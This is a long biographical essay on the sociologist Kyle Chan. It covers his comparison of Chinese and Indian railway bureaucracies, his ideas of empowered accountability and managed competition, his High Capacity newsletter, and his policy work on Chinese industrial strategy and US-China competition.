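# Kyle Chan: from Princeton sociology to the Brookings China Center

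## Who is Kyle Chan, and how did he come to study China?

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies how the Chinese state builds industries and infrastructure. His doctoral research compared railways in China and India. He now writes mostly about technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and the rivalry between the United States and China. He has been a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, since October 2025, and he writes the newsletter High Capacity. Much of his work concerns industrial policy, which is government support for chosen industries or technologies through finance, infrastructure, public purchasing, rules or subsidies.

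Chan has a wider audience than most sociologists. According to his Brookings staff profile, he has testified before the House Select Committee on China and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and has published in the New York Times, the Financial Times and Foreign Affairs. In 2025 The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, called his newsletter a "must-read" on China's industrial policy. That year Chan told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that Chinese strength in one industry after another had led other governments to reconsider industrial policy. This helps to explain the interest in his work. Chan also thought that scholars with long experience of China had mostly been talking to each other, while people in Washington and Silicon Valley knew little of what those scholars knew. He tries to write for both groups.

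### From economics to sociology

Chan grew up in Los Angeles, the child of immigrants from Hong Kong, and earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Chicago. He traces his fascination with China to trips he made there as a student. In *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, a Brookings interview with Ryan Hass, the director of its China centre, he recalls new highways and skyscrapers, heavy air pollution and the weary faces of migrant workers. By his account, he first visited Beijing as an adult in about 2005 or 2006. On Manifold, he remembered the city as somewhat chaotic, a place to buy cheap, cobbled-together electronics. He was puzzled that China had defied much of the conventional wisdom on economic development and still transformed itself within a generation.

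After college, Chan volunteered for a few months at a nongovernmental organisation in Delhi, then worked in management consulting for a few years. India gave him a comparison with China. It was also changing fast, with similar ambitions and growing pains, but it seemed to work in a fundamentally different way. Chan thought the difference went beyond China having an authoritarian government and India being a democracy. He told Brookings that he wanted to understand how the two countries worked at a "systems level", so he left consulting to take a doctorate in sociology.

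He does not define the phrase in that interview, but his description of his method on Manifold helps explain it. Chan works at what he calls the meso level, between research on what a country's top leaders are thinking and research on individual officials or single companies. He studies how a bureaucracy divides its tasks, which office may take which decision, and who has to answer when something goes wrong. Two countries can both have a ministry of railways and still differ greatly at this level, in ways that comparing their constitutions or their leaders' speeches would not reveal.

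On the podcast, Chan gave a second reason for changing discipline after graduating in economics. Since college, he had wanted to know why some countries are rich and others poor. He valued the statistical tools of economics and did not object to randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people or places to a programme by lot and compare the results with those of a group left out. But he felt that economists were asking narrower and narrower questions and overlooking many of the largest influences on development because they are hard to measure. Sociology let him combine interviews with officials, company accounts and other evidence in a single argument. With two countries and mixed evidence, however, a researcher cannot isolate a cause as cleanly as in a trial, a limitation that also applies to Chan's later work.

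Chan also holds a master's degree in political sociology from the London School of Economics. Brookings lists it without a year, so it is unclear whether he took it before or after his consulting job. If he took it before, his move away from economics began before he became a consultant.

Both explanations are recollections from 2025, when Chan was already well known as a writer on Chinese technology, and people tend to tidy their own histories. But an older document supports his recollection that he began with a large question about development and came to technology later. *Kyle Chan* (2022), from Peking University's Center for Social Research, is dated March 2022, but it describes him as a visiting student for 2017-18, so it must have been written around then. It lists his interests as state capacity and the role of the state in development, especially in providing public goods such as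 infrastructure. The only technology it mentions is high-speed trains.

### The Princeton doctorate

According to the same profile, Chan was in the fourth year of Princeton University's doctoral programme in sociology in 2017-18, which implies that he began in about 2014. He was then doing fieldwork on China's high-speed railways and wanted to know which features of Chinese organisations and institutions made the country so good at building infrastructure.

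The term for what he was trying to explain is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Suppose that two governments both announce a new railway line and set aside the money. One opens the line on schedule, while officials in the other are still arguing years later over who may approve the route. The two may want exactly the same thing, and the first has more state capacity, at least for railways. (A government can be good at building track and bad at running schools or collecting taxes.)

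Scholars disagree about where this ability comes from. Like Chan, Barbiero and Zhou compare China with India in *Culture and Economic Development in Late Comers* and attribute the gap in economic performance to state capacity. But they trace that capacity to culture and history, including China's early adoption of a unified language, while Chan traces it to the design of the bureaucracy. If Chan is right, there is much more room for reform, because a government can change its lines of authority within a few years but can do little about its country's linguistic history. Both accounts could be partly true, since history may shape which bureaucratic designs a country ends up with.

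Much of the organisation that Chan studied consists of state-owned enterprises, companies that a government owns or controls. They include China's railway project companies, which the state forms to manage the building of particular lines. Others are enormous. Lin and Milhaupt noted in *We Are the (National) Champions*, a Stanford Law Review article, that most of the Chinese firms among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue were state-owned enterprises. These firms belonged to huge corporate groups whose ultimate controlling shareholder was a single central government agency, SASAC. It is hard to tell from state ownership alone how such a group works from day to day, or how much its subsidiaries compete with one another. Chan took up that question in one of two articles he published in 2022. The other compared the Chinese and Indian railway bureaucracies.

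Accounts of the length of his fieldwork vary slightly. In *Comparing the Railway Bureaucracies in China and India with Kyle Chan*, an interview about both articles, the hosts of The Belt and Road Podcast say he spent two years in the field across the two countries. *Kyle Chan*, a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gives the same figure. Chan himself speaks of several years. Both could be right if he spread two years of work over a longer period, which is common in doctoral research.

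Chan probably finished his doctorate between late 2022 and early 2025. The podcast episode has no date, but the hosts introduce him as a doctoral student, and one of them recommends *Tár*, a film that reached cinemas in the autumn of 2022. He had the degree by February 2025, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), whose biography of him, USCC's *Kyle Chan*, calls him Dr. Chan. Brookings, the commission and the Chamber of Commerce all leave out the year of the doctorate, the title of the dissertation and the names of his advisers. The commission does say that the dissertation was about state-led railway development in China and India.

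### A wider subject

Chan stayed on in Princeton's sociology department as a postdoctoral researcher, a temporary post that people who have recently finished a doctorate typically use to publish and look for a permanent job. He was also affiliated with Princeton's Wythes Center on Contemporary China and its M. S. Chadha Center for Global India. The terms and starting date of his appointment are not public, but such posts are usually short. A Princeton advertisement for 2026-27, *Postdoctoral Research Associate-Wythes Center on Contemporary China*, offers one year with the possibility of a second. By 2025 Chan was also a lecturer.

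In these years he moved from railways to industrial policy more broadly. He told Manifold that he had come to see how much the two subjects overlap. Railways and new industries both need investment that pays off only after many years. Both also need coordination. Nobody wants to build a battery factory before there are carmakers to supply, and carmakers hesitate while batteries are scarce. A government can sometimes break this deadlock. Chan found similar Chinese habits in both fields, and in some cases similar institutions. The state tends to overinvest rather than underinvest, puts scale and speed first, and tolerates duplication. Chan said this could be called an appetite for risk, or waste. But he saw that industrial policy covers many more sectors and often works through private companies, whose markets the state tries to shape.

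China's high-speed trains are an example of industrial policy. Chan told Brookings that China pushed foreign train manufacturers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms and share their technology. It also set up specialised research laboratories, and then developed its own models. China wanted to build a train industry as well as a railway, and buying finished trains from abroad would have provided only the railway.

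The support Chan describes goes well beyond subsidies and includes help with financing, infrastructure, permits and even sales. Much of it comes from provincial and city governments that compete to attract investment and promote local firms. This competition can lead to brutal price wars and more factories than the market needs, but also to companies that are hard to beat abroad. Chan gives as much prominence to China's existing industrial base as to policy. Its electric-car makers could draw on strengths in consumer electronics, batteries and conventional cars, and its robot makers on a large network of firms that supply motors, sensors and gearboxes. This base makes the effect of any single policy difficult to measure, especially since earlier policies helped build it.

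Many American economists, as Hsu recalled on the podcast, have long thought that industrial policy leads to disaster because governments choose badly and carry out their choices even worse. Their usual example is Solyndra, a Californian solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 and left the federal government to cover a loan it had guaranteed. Chan replies that Americans have let one failure haunt them for years. In his view, China treats its industrial policy as a portfolio and accepts that some projects will fail as long as the sector as a whole advances. He argues that government help matters most between the prototype and the commercial product, when private investors often hold back. It is reasonable to judge venture capital by its whole portfolio, and there is no obvious reason to judge public investment differently. But this argument supports China's record only if the total gains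 exceed the total losses, including those of local governments that backed the wrong firms, and Chan does not make that comparison in the interview.

In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce said Chan was writing a book about how China came to dominate industries such as solar power, electric vehicles and consumer electronics, which the United States, Japan and others had once led. Brookings' profile of him does not mention the book.

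### RAND and Brookings

While at Princeton, Chan was also an adjunct researcher at the RAND Corporation, a large American nonprofit research organisation that began as an Air Force project after the Second World War and still works mainly for US government agencies. Adjunct researchers contribute to particular projects without joining the permanent staff, and often have a main job elsewhere. His work there included co-writing a report on Chinese AI policy. He held both positions in February 2025, according to the USCC, and his undated author page at Phenomenal World, a magazine of political economy, also lists both. The start date of his RAND work is not on record, but Brookings described it as a former post when it introduced him as a new fellow.

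Brookings is also a nonprofit, and is about a century old. It depends less than RAND on government commissions and gets its money from a range of donors. Fellows at such think tanks research public policy and write for officials, journalists and the general public, usually without a professor's regular teaching duties. They publish under their own names. Brookings states that each publication represents only its authors' views, so Chan's opinions on export controls or AI are his own.

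Chan works in the John L. Thornton China Center, part of Brookings' Foreign Policy program. Some of its fellows came from government. Brookings' *Jonathan Czin is Appointed the Michael H. Armacost Chair* (2024) describes Czin's decades of public service at the highest levels of US intelligence. Chan came instead through research that involved railway ministries and long train journeys. He was also a 2025 fellow of the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations.

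He appears to have still held the Brookings post in December 2026. The undated staff profile gives his title in the present tense. The latest dated evidence is Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast page from September 2026 that names him as one of the institution's experts.

| Date | Study or post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2005-06 | Bachelor's degree in economics, University of Chicago | Estimate from his account of student trips to China on Manifold; no graduation year available |
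| Unknown | Master's degree in political sociology, London School of Economics | Brookings lists the degree without a year |
| After college | A few months at an NGO in Delhi, then a few years in management consulting | His own account to Brookings, without years |
| About 2014 | Start of the doctorate in sociology, Princeton | Inference from his fourth-year status in 2017-18 |
| 2017-18 | Visiting student, Peking University | Peking University's Center for Social Research |
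| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Completion of the doctorate | Inference from The Belt and Road Podcast and the USCC |
| By February 2025, until that year | Postdoctoral researcher, Princeton | USCC; starting date unknown |
| By February 2025, until that year | Adjunct researcher, RAND | USCC; starting date unknown |
| From October 2025 | Fellow, John L. Thornton China Center, Brookings | Brookings |

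## What did his Princeton research find about railways in China and India?

India once had a much better railway than China. According to a 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary, India had nearly 54,000 km of track at independence in 1947, while China had about 27,000 km, of which civil war had left barely 8,000 km usable. By 2015 China had about 110,000 km, while India had added only about 11,000 km. China had also built the world's largest high-speed network in less than a decade. Chan told Brookings that this network now has more than 30,000 miles (about 48,000 km) of track.

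Chan's doctoral research tried to explain why China's railways had overtaken India's. The state controls the railways in both countries, so the usual argument about private and public ownership can't explain the difference.

The Institute of Chinese Studies' *China's Bullet Trains* (2019) summarises a talk Chan gave in Delhi on how China's high-speed network came about. Freight, especially coal, was congesting the lines. Chinese engineers had worked on fast trains since the 1990s, and the railways had raised speeds on existing lines in six rounds. In 2003 the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, adopted a strategy of "leapfrog development", and a 2004 national plan called for 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020. After the global financial crisis, the government put almost a quarter of its stimulus money into railways. New passenger lines also helped freight by freeing space on the old tracks.

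India's railways have the same congestion but have not had the same relief. In *India needs a national bullet train system*, an essay that India Shipping News reposted, Chan wrote that Indian freight trains average under 24 km an hour, partly because they share crowded junctions with passenger trains.

To find out what explained the difference, he interviewed state railway officials in both countries during his fieldwork. Interviews can reveal things that figures on spending and track length cannot, such as whose approval a project is waiting for. But officials may flatter their own office or blame another. Chan also knew before he started which country had succeeded, so he risked treating any striking difference between the bureaucracies as the cause.

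### Power and blame

Chan almost certainly set out his findings in *State Capacity and Institutional Structure* (2019), a paper for the American Sociological Association, though a library record of the paper omits the author's name. The paper has the same subject as his dissertation and draws on the same two years of fieldwork, and he published an article on the same comparison, *The organizational roots of state capacity*, in 2022.

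Chan argues that the gap between the two countries' railways comes partly from how each bureaucracy distributes power and responsibility among its officials. He accepts that China's authoritarian system and higher investment may also matter, but argues that they do not fully explain the gap.

His central idea is "empowered accountability", in which officials' power to decide matches what they must answer for. Officials with great power who answer to nobody can be reckless or corrupt. Those who must answer for a project they cannot control will look for ways to avoid blame, and the easiest way is often to decide nothing.

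Chan then distinguishes nodal structures, which concentrate authority and accountability in key posts and offices, from diffuse ones, which spread them over many. He argues that nodal structures tend to produce more empowered accountability and so carry out policy more smoothly, while diffuse structures tend towards paralysis, with nobody clearly responsible for the result. He classes China's railway institutions as nodal and India's as diffuse, and attributes India's chronic delays to its diffuse structure.

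In a hypothetical example, builders find soft ground where the plans call for a bridge pier, and the engineers want to move the pier thirty metres.

In China, a special project company manages each high-speed line. As Chan explained in Delhi, the company takes equity from the government and the regional railway bureau, hires and supervises contractors, and distributes the money, but builds nothing itself. If the company's manager will be blamed for a late opening, and can also approve the new position, pay for it and tell the contractor to start, then waiting is riskier for the manager than acting. If the change costs more than the manager may spend, the request goes up to an office that is also accountable for the line.

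In a diffuse structure, the civil engineers can propose the pier's new position, but the electrical engineers must redraw the masts for the overhead wires, the signalling department must agree and the finance officers must accept the cost. Any of them can delay the change, and none is responsible for meeting the opening date. A finance officer who approves the change may have to defend the extra spending years later, but asking for another estimate carries no risk. The pier's position can therefore remain unchanged after six months even though everyone has followed the rules.

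Nobody in the example is lazy or incompetent, and replacing the finance officer would achieve little because the next one would face the same incentives. This is why Chan looks at the structure rather than the quality of the staff. But his argument needs evidence of the structure that is independent of the delays. If a researcher infers from late projects that power and accountability are badly matched, using that mismatch to explain the delays is circular. Written rules on who may approve what, or officials' accounts of particular decisions, can provide independent evidence.

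Some outside evidence supports his picture of India. In December 2019 the Indian government announced a plan to cure what Metro Rail Today's *IRMS Indian Railways recruitment policy going off track* calls the railways' "age-old problem of acute departmentalism". It proposed to make the chairman of the Railway Board a chief executive, cut the board from seven members to four and merge seven professional services into one. This was close to a plan for making a diffuse organisation more nodal. But according to the trade magazine, the government had neither an action plan nor agreement among those affected, and the next minister inherited a mess. If the reform had gone through, researchers could have compared delays before and after it within India, a cleaner test than comparing India with China.

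### Competition among state builders

One danger of concentrated authority is that a powerful railway office may depend on a single state-owned builder, and can then do little when the builder performs badly. Chan addressed the building companies in his other 2022 article, *Inside China's state-owned enterprises*, published in the Chinese Journal of Sociology.

Two state-owned groups, China Railway Group and China Railway Construction Corporation, dominate railway building in China. Each has many construction subsidiaries, which compete for contracts even against others in the same group. Chan calls the system "managed competition" because the parent companies keep the rivals roughly equal. They move managers and resources among their subsidiaries so that none becomes too weak to bid or strong enough to crowd out the rest.

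In an ordinary market, a builder that keeps losing contracts shrinks or goes bankrupt, and the winner may end up with most of the business. Under managed competition, the parent can send the loser a better manager or more equipment before that happens, so the project company always has several capable bidders. Chan writes in a newsletter passage, quoted by the blog Interfluidity, that the company can also replace a contractor fairly easily if something goes wrong. This fits his argument about accountability, since a manager who must answer for a line needs a way to discipline its builders.

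Chan's research also shows that a state-owned sector can contain competing firms rather than operate as one enormous company taking orders from above. The railway builders compete far below the level of the single agency that, as Lin and Milhaupt described, controls China's largest central firms. Still, a subsidiary that expects help from its parent has less reason to keep its costs down, and firms with the same ultimate owner may find it easier to share out contracts quietly. Determining whether managed competition works better than an open market would require comparing the price and quality of similar lines built under each system. Chan's evidence supports a more modest conclusion about how China kept several strong builders in business.

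USCC's *Kyle Chan Bio* (2025) lists Current Sociology and Asian Survey among the peer-reviewed journals that have published him, but gives no titles. According to the Chamber of Commerce, he has also written on India's state bureaucracy. It seems likely that the railway comparison appeared in Current Sociology and the work on Indian bureaucracy in Asian Survey, though neither biography matches titles to journals.

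### Could something else explain the gap?

China and India differ in many ways besides the design of their railway bureaucracies, and a comparison of one sector in two countries cannot separate the effects of these differences. The most obvious is money. In the Delhi talk, Chan said that China's annual investment in high-speed rail was five times what Indian Railways spent. Extra money does not by itself get a bridge pier approved, but a railway that spreads a small budget over many projects may finish all of them late, however well it organises its staff. Chan's claim that investment does not explain the whole gap is plausible, but it does not establish how much of the gap investment explains.

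Land acquisition is another difference, and it is hard to separate from the type of government. Chan told his audience in Delhi that acquiring land was among the toughest parts of building the Chinese lines, and that it was easier in the countryside, where there was less political interference. The builders put about 60 per cent of the track on elevated structures, following the Japanese practice of minimising land use. India could copy this design more easily than it could copy a system in which landowners have few ways to resist the state.

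Political priority may be the most serious rival explanation. In *Executive Agency and State Capacity in Development*, Wang (2022) compared similar Chinese-linked railway projects in Kenya and Ethiopia to explain why they turned out so differently. Wang rejects explanations based on bureaucratic capacity and proposes a theory of "political championship", in which leaders commit to a project when their own survival depends on it, and those with strong authority can push it through. China's high-speed railway would fit this theory well. Chan said in Delhi that the government made it a high priority because it displayed advanced technology to the world and helped to win public trust. An Indian prime minister has much less to gain from adding track on a crowded freight route.

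The two explanations predict different outcomes in a country where leaders badly want a railway but have a diffuse bureaucracy. Wang's implies that the project should move quickly anyway, while Chan's implies that it should get stuck unless the leaders first reorganise the people in charge of it. Delhi's metro, built in the same democracy that runs Indian Railways, has a good reputation for finishing on time. Either explanation could account for this, because the metro had strong political backing and a separate company with its own managing director built it.

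The political scientist Xiao Ma, in Phenomenal World's *Bottom-up Bargaining* (2022), argues that bargaining between levels of government explains why some Chinese regions received much more railway investment than others. Chan's national comparison cannot explain that difference, since the same kind of railway bureaucracy served both groups of regions. But Ma is mainly explaining where the money went. Chan is explaining how the state managed to build lines once it had decided to, which it could do very quickly even when a city had lobbied for years to get one.

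*Governing by Rail*, Yuhan Xiao's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of York, tries to explain the scale, speed and uneven spread of railway expansion. Xiao points to the interaction of state capitalism, nation-building and decentralised authoritarian governance, arguing that economic demand, technology and efficiency are not enough to explain it. On this account, a line may serve political purposes that have little to do with passenger numbers. Decentralised governance need not contradict Chan's picture of concentrated authority, because key posts can be in a province or a project company as well as in Beijing. The main disagreement is over how much the motives behind the railway matter, since Chan largely takes the decision to build as given, while Xiao treats it as a main thing to explain.

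Chan's fieldwork makes a good case that bureaucratic structure affects how a project moves from decision to completion, and the rival accounts do not refute this. But it does not show that structure is the main reason China has so much more high-speed railway than India, because China also wanted it more, spent more on it and acquired land more easily.

### The cost of concentrated authority

Liu Zhijun, the minister behind the leapfrog strategy, is an awkward case for Chan. For eight years he had about as much authority over a railway as any one official could. The Communist Party removed him in February 2011 during a corruption investigation, and in 2013 a Beijing court gave him a suspended death sentence for bribery and abuse of power.

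Five months after his removal, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The crash killed forty people and injured 192, according to the social scientist Alvin So. A government inquiry found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and blamed the ministry, among others, for allowing its use. The ministry then built lines, ran trains and regulated the railways, so officials under pressure to open lines quickly worked for the same body that was supposed to check that the lines were safe.

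Chan could reply that this was a failure of empowered accountability, because Liu had far more power than accountability. That would be correct by Chan's definition. But the high-speed programme took off under Liu, even though power and accountability were so badly matched at the top. Perhaps concentrated power alone produced the rapid progress, and accountability mattered less than Chan supposes. Comparing China with India cannot settle the question, since in Chan's account India's railways have neither concentrated power nor a match between power and accountability.

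Later events give Chan a better answer. In 2013, according to So, the State Council, China's cabinet, dissolved the railway ministry and divided its work among the transport ministry, a new railway administration and a state-owned railway corporation. China went on building, and most of its present high-speed network opened after the break-up. It therefore did not need an all-powerful minister who also oversaw safety. It kept the project companies and the competing builders, the parts of the system where Chan's argument is most convincing.

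The abstract of his 2019 paper does not discuss corruption or accidents. It treats state capacity mainly as the ability to execute projects, which a government can have and still choose bad projects. In Delhi, Chan was franker about the financial cost. He called the debt behind the network a big problem, said that the state-owned China Development Bank held about a third of railway debt, and noted that most lines lost money except where traffic was very heavy. A loss-making line may still be worth having because of its wider benefits. In his essay on India, Chan cites research finding that high-speed rail cut the number of trucks on Chinese highways by 15 per cent by freeing capacity for rail freight. But somebody has to weigh such benefits against each line's debt, and a bureaucracy that rewards managers for opening lines on time gives them little reason to ask whether a line should be built.

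### Learning from foreign train makers

According to a research summary published by the LSE, Liu also decided, rather abruptly, in 2004 that foreign suppliers would have to transfer their technology. That decision turned the railway programme into an industrial one. Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier of Canada and Kawasaki of Japan all signed contracts with China's two big train manufacturers.

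According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, a foreign company had to agree to transfer key technology to a Chinese manufacturer before it could bid, and the finished train had to carry a Chinese trademark. The State Council wanted later improvements as well as existing designs. Foreign firms could provide training, but the Chinese companies eventually had to be able to manage without them. Concentrated authority was useful here too, because four foreign groups wanted access to an enormous market and a single ministry controlled that access.

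How much technology the foreign companies actually handed over is disputed. *Heading Off Track* (2021), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that is very critical of Chinese trade policy, describes forced technology transfer, huge subsidies and procurement rules that increasingly penalised foreign bidders. Jia Limin, who headed China's high-speed rail innovation programme, told the journalist Krystal Hu that China could have achieved nothing without the foreign companies, but that they would not share any core technology. In 2006 the government set out to develop its own, and mobilised more than 10,000 experts, researchers and engineers.

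Each side has an interest in its version, since Jia's makes the Chinese achievement look more original and ITIF's supports a tougher trade policy. The two versions conflict less than they seem to. A contract can require a company to hand over drawings and train workers, but its engineers can still avoid explaining why a part has a certain shape. Chinese engineers would then have had a working train to build from but still much to work out. This fits Chan's account of joint ventures followed by Chinese designs.

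China did not use managed competition throughout its rail industry. The state kept many competing firms in track construction but allowed almost no competition in train manufacturing. It made its two main state-owned train manufacturers merge into one company, CRRC, which ITIF says has about 95 per cent of the country's high-speed rail market.

Chan told his Delhi audience that all large developing countries should trade market access for technology, although he thought the trade war might now make this harder for China. Indian engineers had complained to him that their country's bullet train deal with Japan was expensive and brought no technology transfer. But his advice depends on the bargaining power of a market that foreign firms are desperate to enter, and on domestic manufacturers that can learn from the technology they receive.

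Chan told Brookings that he then began to notice the same pattern of learning in solar cells, telecom equipment, semiconductors and AI. High-speed rail became one of several cases in his planned book, according to Manifold's *Kyle Chan on the Future of US-China Competition*.

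## How did his newsletter and RAND work bring him into policy debates?

Chan began writing his newsletter, High Capacity, while at Princeton. It was running by the summer of 2024, when ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published one of his essays and recommended High Capacity to its readers. Reletter's *High Capacity*, a directory entry from 2026, lists the newsletter as two years old, so it probably started in 2023 or 2024. All the posts were free. SideStack's *High Capacity*, another directory entry, lists optional paid support at $5 a month or $60 a year and more than 8,000 free subscribers at that early stage.

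Chan first described his subject as industrial policy, clean technology, electric vehicles, infrastructure and development, particularly in China and India. A later description, listed among the newsletter a/symmetric's recommendations, drops India and infrastructure and covers Chinese technology and industrial policy, including supply chains, AI, trade and economic competition. Phenomenal World still used the older description beside a review he published in May 2025, months after he had begun writing about AI.

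Chan's railway research used India as a comparison, but he later dropped it, and most of his later cases come from China alone. This makes it harder to tell what Chinese policy achieved and what would have happened without it.

By February 2026 he had added a podcast, also called High Capacity, in which he interviews experts on AI, robotics, electric vehicles and biotechnology. My Podcast Data lists seven episodes, about one a fortnight, and a peak of number 82 in Apple's British technology chart in March 2026.

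### Mirror images and overlapping industries

The ChinaTalk essay, *Third Plenum Industrial Policy*, covered a July 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee at which the leadership set out its economic plans. Chan argued that the United States and China were copying each other's industrial policy. He joked in the subtitle that the emperor's new clothes were "just vintage". He made the same point in 2025, noting that the meeting's plan repeated many of the target industries of Made in China 2025, a programme from ten years earlier.

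A government can copy a tariff or a subsidy in a few months, but if Chan is right about the Chinese and Indian railways, the organisation that carries out a long project is much harder to copy. The essay therefore leaves open whether American imitation would work.

Chan published his newsletter's best-known argument on 22 January 2025, in *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*. He argues that in China, industries such as smartphones, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and robotics share companies and technologies, so progress in one helps the others. Two weeks later, he supplied much of the supporting detail in testimony printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025).

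The chain can start with phones. Apple's contract manufacturer, Foxconn, built its iPhone factory in Zhengzhou after the city offered tax breaks, loans and help recruiting workers. Apple's engineers then taught new production techniques to Chinese suppliers such as BOE and Lens Technology. By 2024, 87 per cent of Apple's 187 suppliers had production facilities in China, and many of the Chinese suppliers also sold components to Chinese phone companies such as Vivo and Oppo.

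Phones need light, reliable lithium batteries. An electric car needs a much bigger battery, but much of the chemistry and factory experience carries over. The economist Barry Naughton, who testified alongside Chan, also traced China's electric vehicle industry to a dense network of local battery and component producers. Once carmakers buy batteries in bulk, the price falls for other buyers. The cars also create a market for electric motors, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Robot makers can then buy their batteries, motors and sensors from suppliers that carmakers have already helped to grow, and carmakers use some of the robots in their factories.

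In an interview with the newsletter AI Proem, Chan discussed "Swiss Army Knife companies" that span several of these industries, such as Huawei and Xiaomi, which makes both phones and electric cars. Chan has called Huawei the crown jewel of China's industrial policy. Naughton told the commission that Huawei provides capital, management skills and technical expertise to other companies along the chip supply chain. He infers that the government works through Huawei because it cannot do this job itself. In the railway case, by contrast, the ministry and its project companies did the coordinating.

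The chain also has a gap, which Chan himself reported. Foreign chipmakers supply more than 90 per cent of the semiconductors that Chinese carmakers use, although Beijing has pressed the carmakers to buy domestic ones. Demand from a huge domestic car industry has not been enough to create a competitive chip supplier. Naughton's explanation is that Chinese policy works best where many small firms can enter an industry and compete, as they did in batteries and solar panels. An advanced chip factory needs a very wide range of equipment and precise coordination from the start, so the state does not have many small entrants to support.

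Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the links between industries. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) systematically reviews Chinese-language sources and finds that Chinese policy concentrates on technology links between government-defined types of industry. This is good evidence that Beijing wants the overlaps, though policy documents cannot show how far it caused them. In High Capacity, Chan reports that the Chinese scholar Lu Feng also thinks progress in one sector drives progress in others, and that Lu expects China's industrial base to help it in AI because factories and AI models will improve each other.

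### Testimony on Made in China 2025

The hearing on 6 February 2025 was about a 2015 plan by China's State Council to make the country a leader in ten areas of advanced manufacturing. Chan told the commissioners that China had succeeded or made significant progress in most of the target sectors. He said China's net exports of manufactured goods were more than $1.8 trillion in 2023, and cited a United Nations projection that the country would account for 45 per cent of global industrial production by 2030.

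He then described how China acquires foreign technology, changes course after failures and helps its companies compete abroad. On technology, he repeated the story of the high-speed trains and added Tesla's. When Tesla built a plant in Shanghai, the city's government pressed it to use Chinese suppliers. Tesla developed an enormous casting machine, the "giga press", with the Chinese company LK Group and its Italian subsidiary. Chinese carmakers soon bought similar machines and could make large parts faster and more cheaply. By 2022, according to a Tesla executive, more than 95 per cent of the Shanghai plant's supply chain was local.

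Trading market access for technology produced a world leader in trains but disappointed in conventional cars. By 2000 China had more than 70 joint ventures with foreign carmakers and over 500 in car parts. Production grew, but Chinese critics complained that the policy had enriched foreign companies without producing strong independent brands. One likely reason for the difference is that foreign carmakers, unlike the train makers, could deal with many local partners and sell to millions of drivers.

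Chan cites the car industry as evidence of China's ability to adapt. In the late 1990s, carmakers such as Geely and Chery entered the industry with local government backing. Beijing at first considered them unauthorised but gradually came to support them. From 2007 the science minister, Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer, led a campaign to overtake foreign carmakers with electric vehicles. The government backed battery cars, hybrids and fuel cells at the same time. Cities bought electric buses, and Beijing and Shanghai exempted electric cars from some driving restrictions. By the time Chan testified, more than half of new cars bought in China were electric or hybrid.

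Chinese solar manufacturers grew by selling to European countries that subsidised solar energy, but lost much of that market when those countries cut their support after the 2008 financial crisis. American and European tariffs followed. China responded with state bank loans and policies to install far more solar power at home.

In Chan's account, Chinese companies' success at home hurts foreign competitors twice, first by taking their Chinese customers and later by creating stronger rivals abroad. In industrial robots, Chinese firms had already taken over half of the domestic market from companies such as Japan's Fanuc and Switzerland's ABB. But Chinese firms lose their political advantages when they expand abroad, and Chan noted that foreign governments' responses to Chinese electric cars varied widely. The United States had all but shut them out, the European Union was using tariffs to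 encourage local factories, and Thailand and Hungary were seeking Chinese investment.

He recommended that Washington support industries in which American companies were still strong, because keeping an industry is easier than rebuilding one. He also said it should restrict American high-tech companies from setting up factories and research centres in China, even to make outdated technology. In batteries and electric vehicles, where the United States was behind, he thought it should copy China and demand technology from Chinese companies in return for access to the American market.

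Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, asked whether the Chinese were too smart to fall for their own methods. Chan admitted that this would be a problem, since there were already efforts to stop Chinese firms from sharing core technology, but he thought some might still make a deal. However, he also reported in his written testimony that China's commerce ministry had told carmakers to keep their most important electric vehicle technology at home, which is a strong reason to doubt that they would. China's own joint ventures in cars had disappointing results, which is another reason for American officials to be cautious.

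Commissioner Jonathan Stivers asked which sectors to watch next. Chan pointed to American makers of advanced manufacturing equipment, which are less famous than Apple but supply the machines that high-end factories need. He proposed a review to identify those in financial trouble or under Chinese pressure. When another commissioner, Cliff Sims, asked whether the United States should steal Chinese technology in return, Chan talked about tariffs instead. On aircraft, he warned Commissioner Michael Kuiken against assuming that engineering difficulties would hold China back permanently.

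The newsletter's influence on his testimony was clearest when Commissioner Leland Miller asked why Beijing thought other countries would keep accepting its exports. Chan answered with the argument about overlapping industries that he had published two weeks earlier. He gave the example of drone delivery, which draws on China's existing strengths in drones, sensors, electronics and AI. At the end, Miller asked each witness for a brief rating of export controls, and Chan called them "absolutely critical".

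*Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report published in November 2025, makes a similar argument. It describes an "industrial commons", a base of resources that many Chinese companies can use much as they use roads and bridges. The idea may not have come from Chan, because Naughton had mentioned technological spillovers at the same hearing, and the third witness, Liza Tobin, had called manufacturing an enabler of other critical technologies.

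### The New York Times essay

Chan reached a much larger audience on 19 May 2025 with a New York Times essay headlined "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." New Savanna's *Are we living in the Chinese century?* (2025) reproduces the opening, in which Chan wrote that a Chinese century may already have begun and that historians may come to see the first months of Donald Trump's second term as the turning point. He argued that a temporary truce in the trade war did not change this. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kyle Chan's Op-Ed ominously warns* (2025), he added that tariffs would not persuade China to give up a state-led approach that had worked so well.

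Chan (2025) acknowledged that China had a long property slump, a shrinking workforce and an ageing population. He answered that sceptics had predicted China's decline for years and had always been wrong. But their past mistakes do not make an ageing population less of a burden. His solar and car examples support his better argument, that the state can change policy and move resources.

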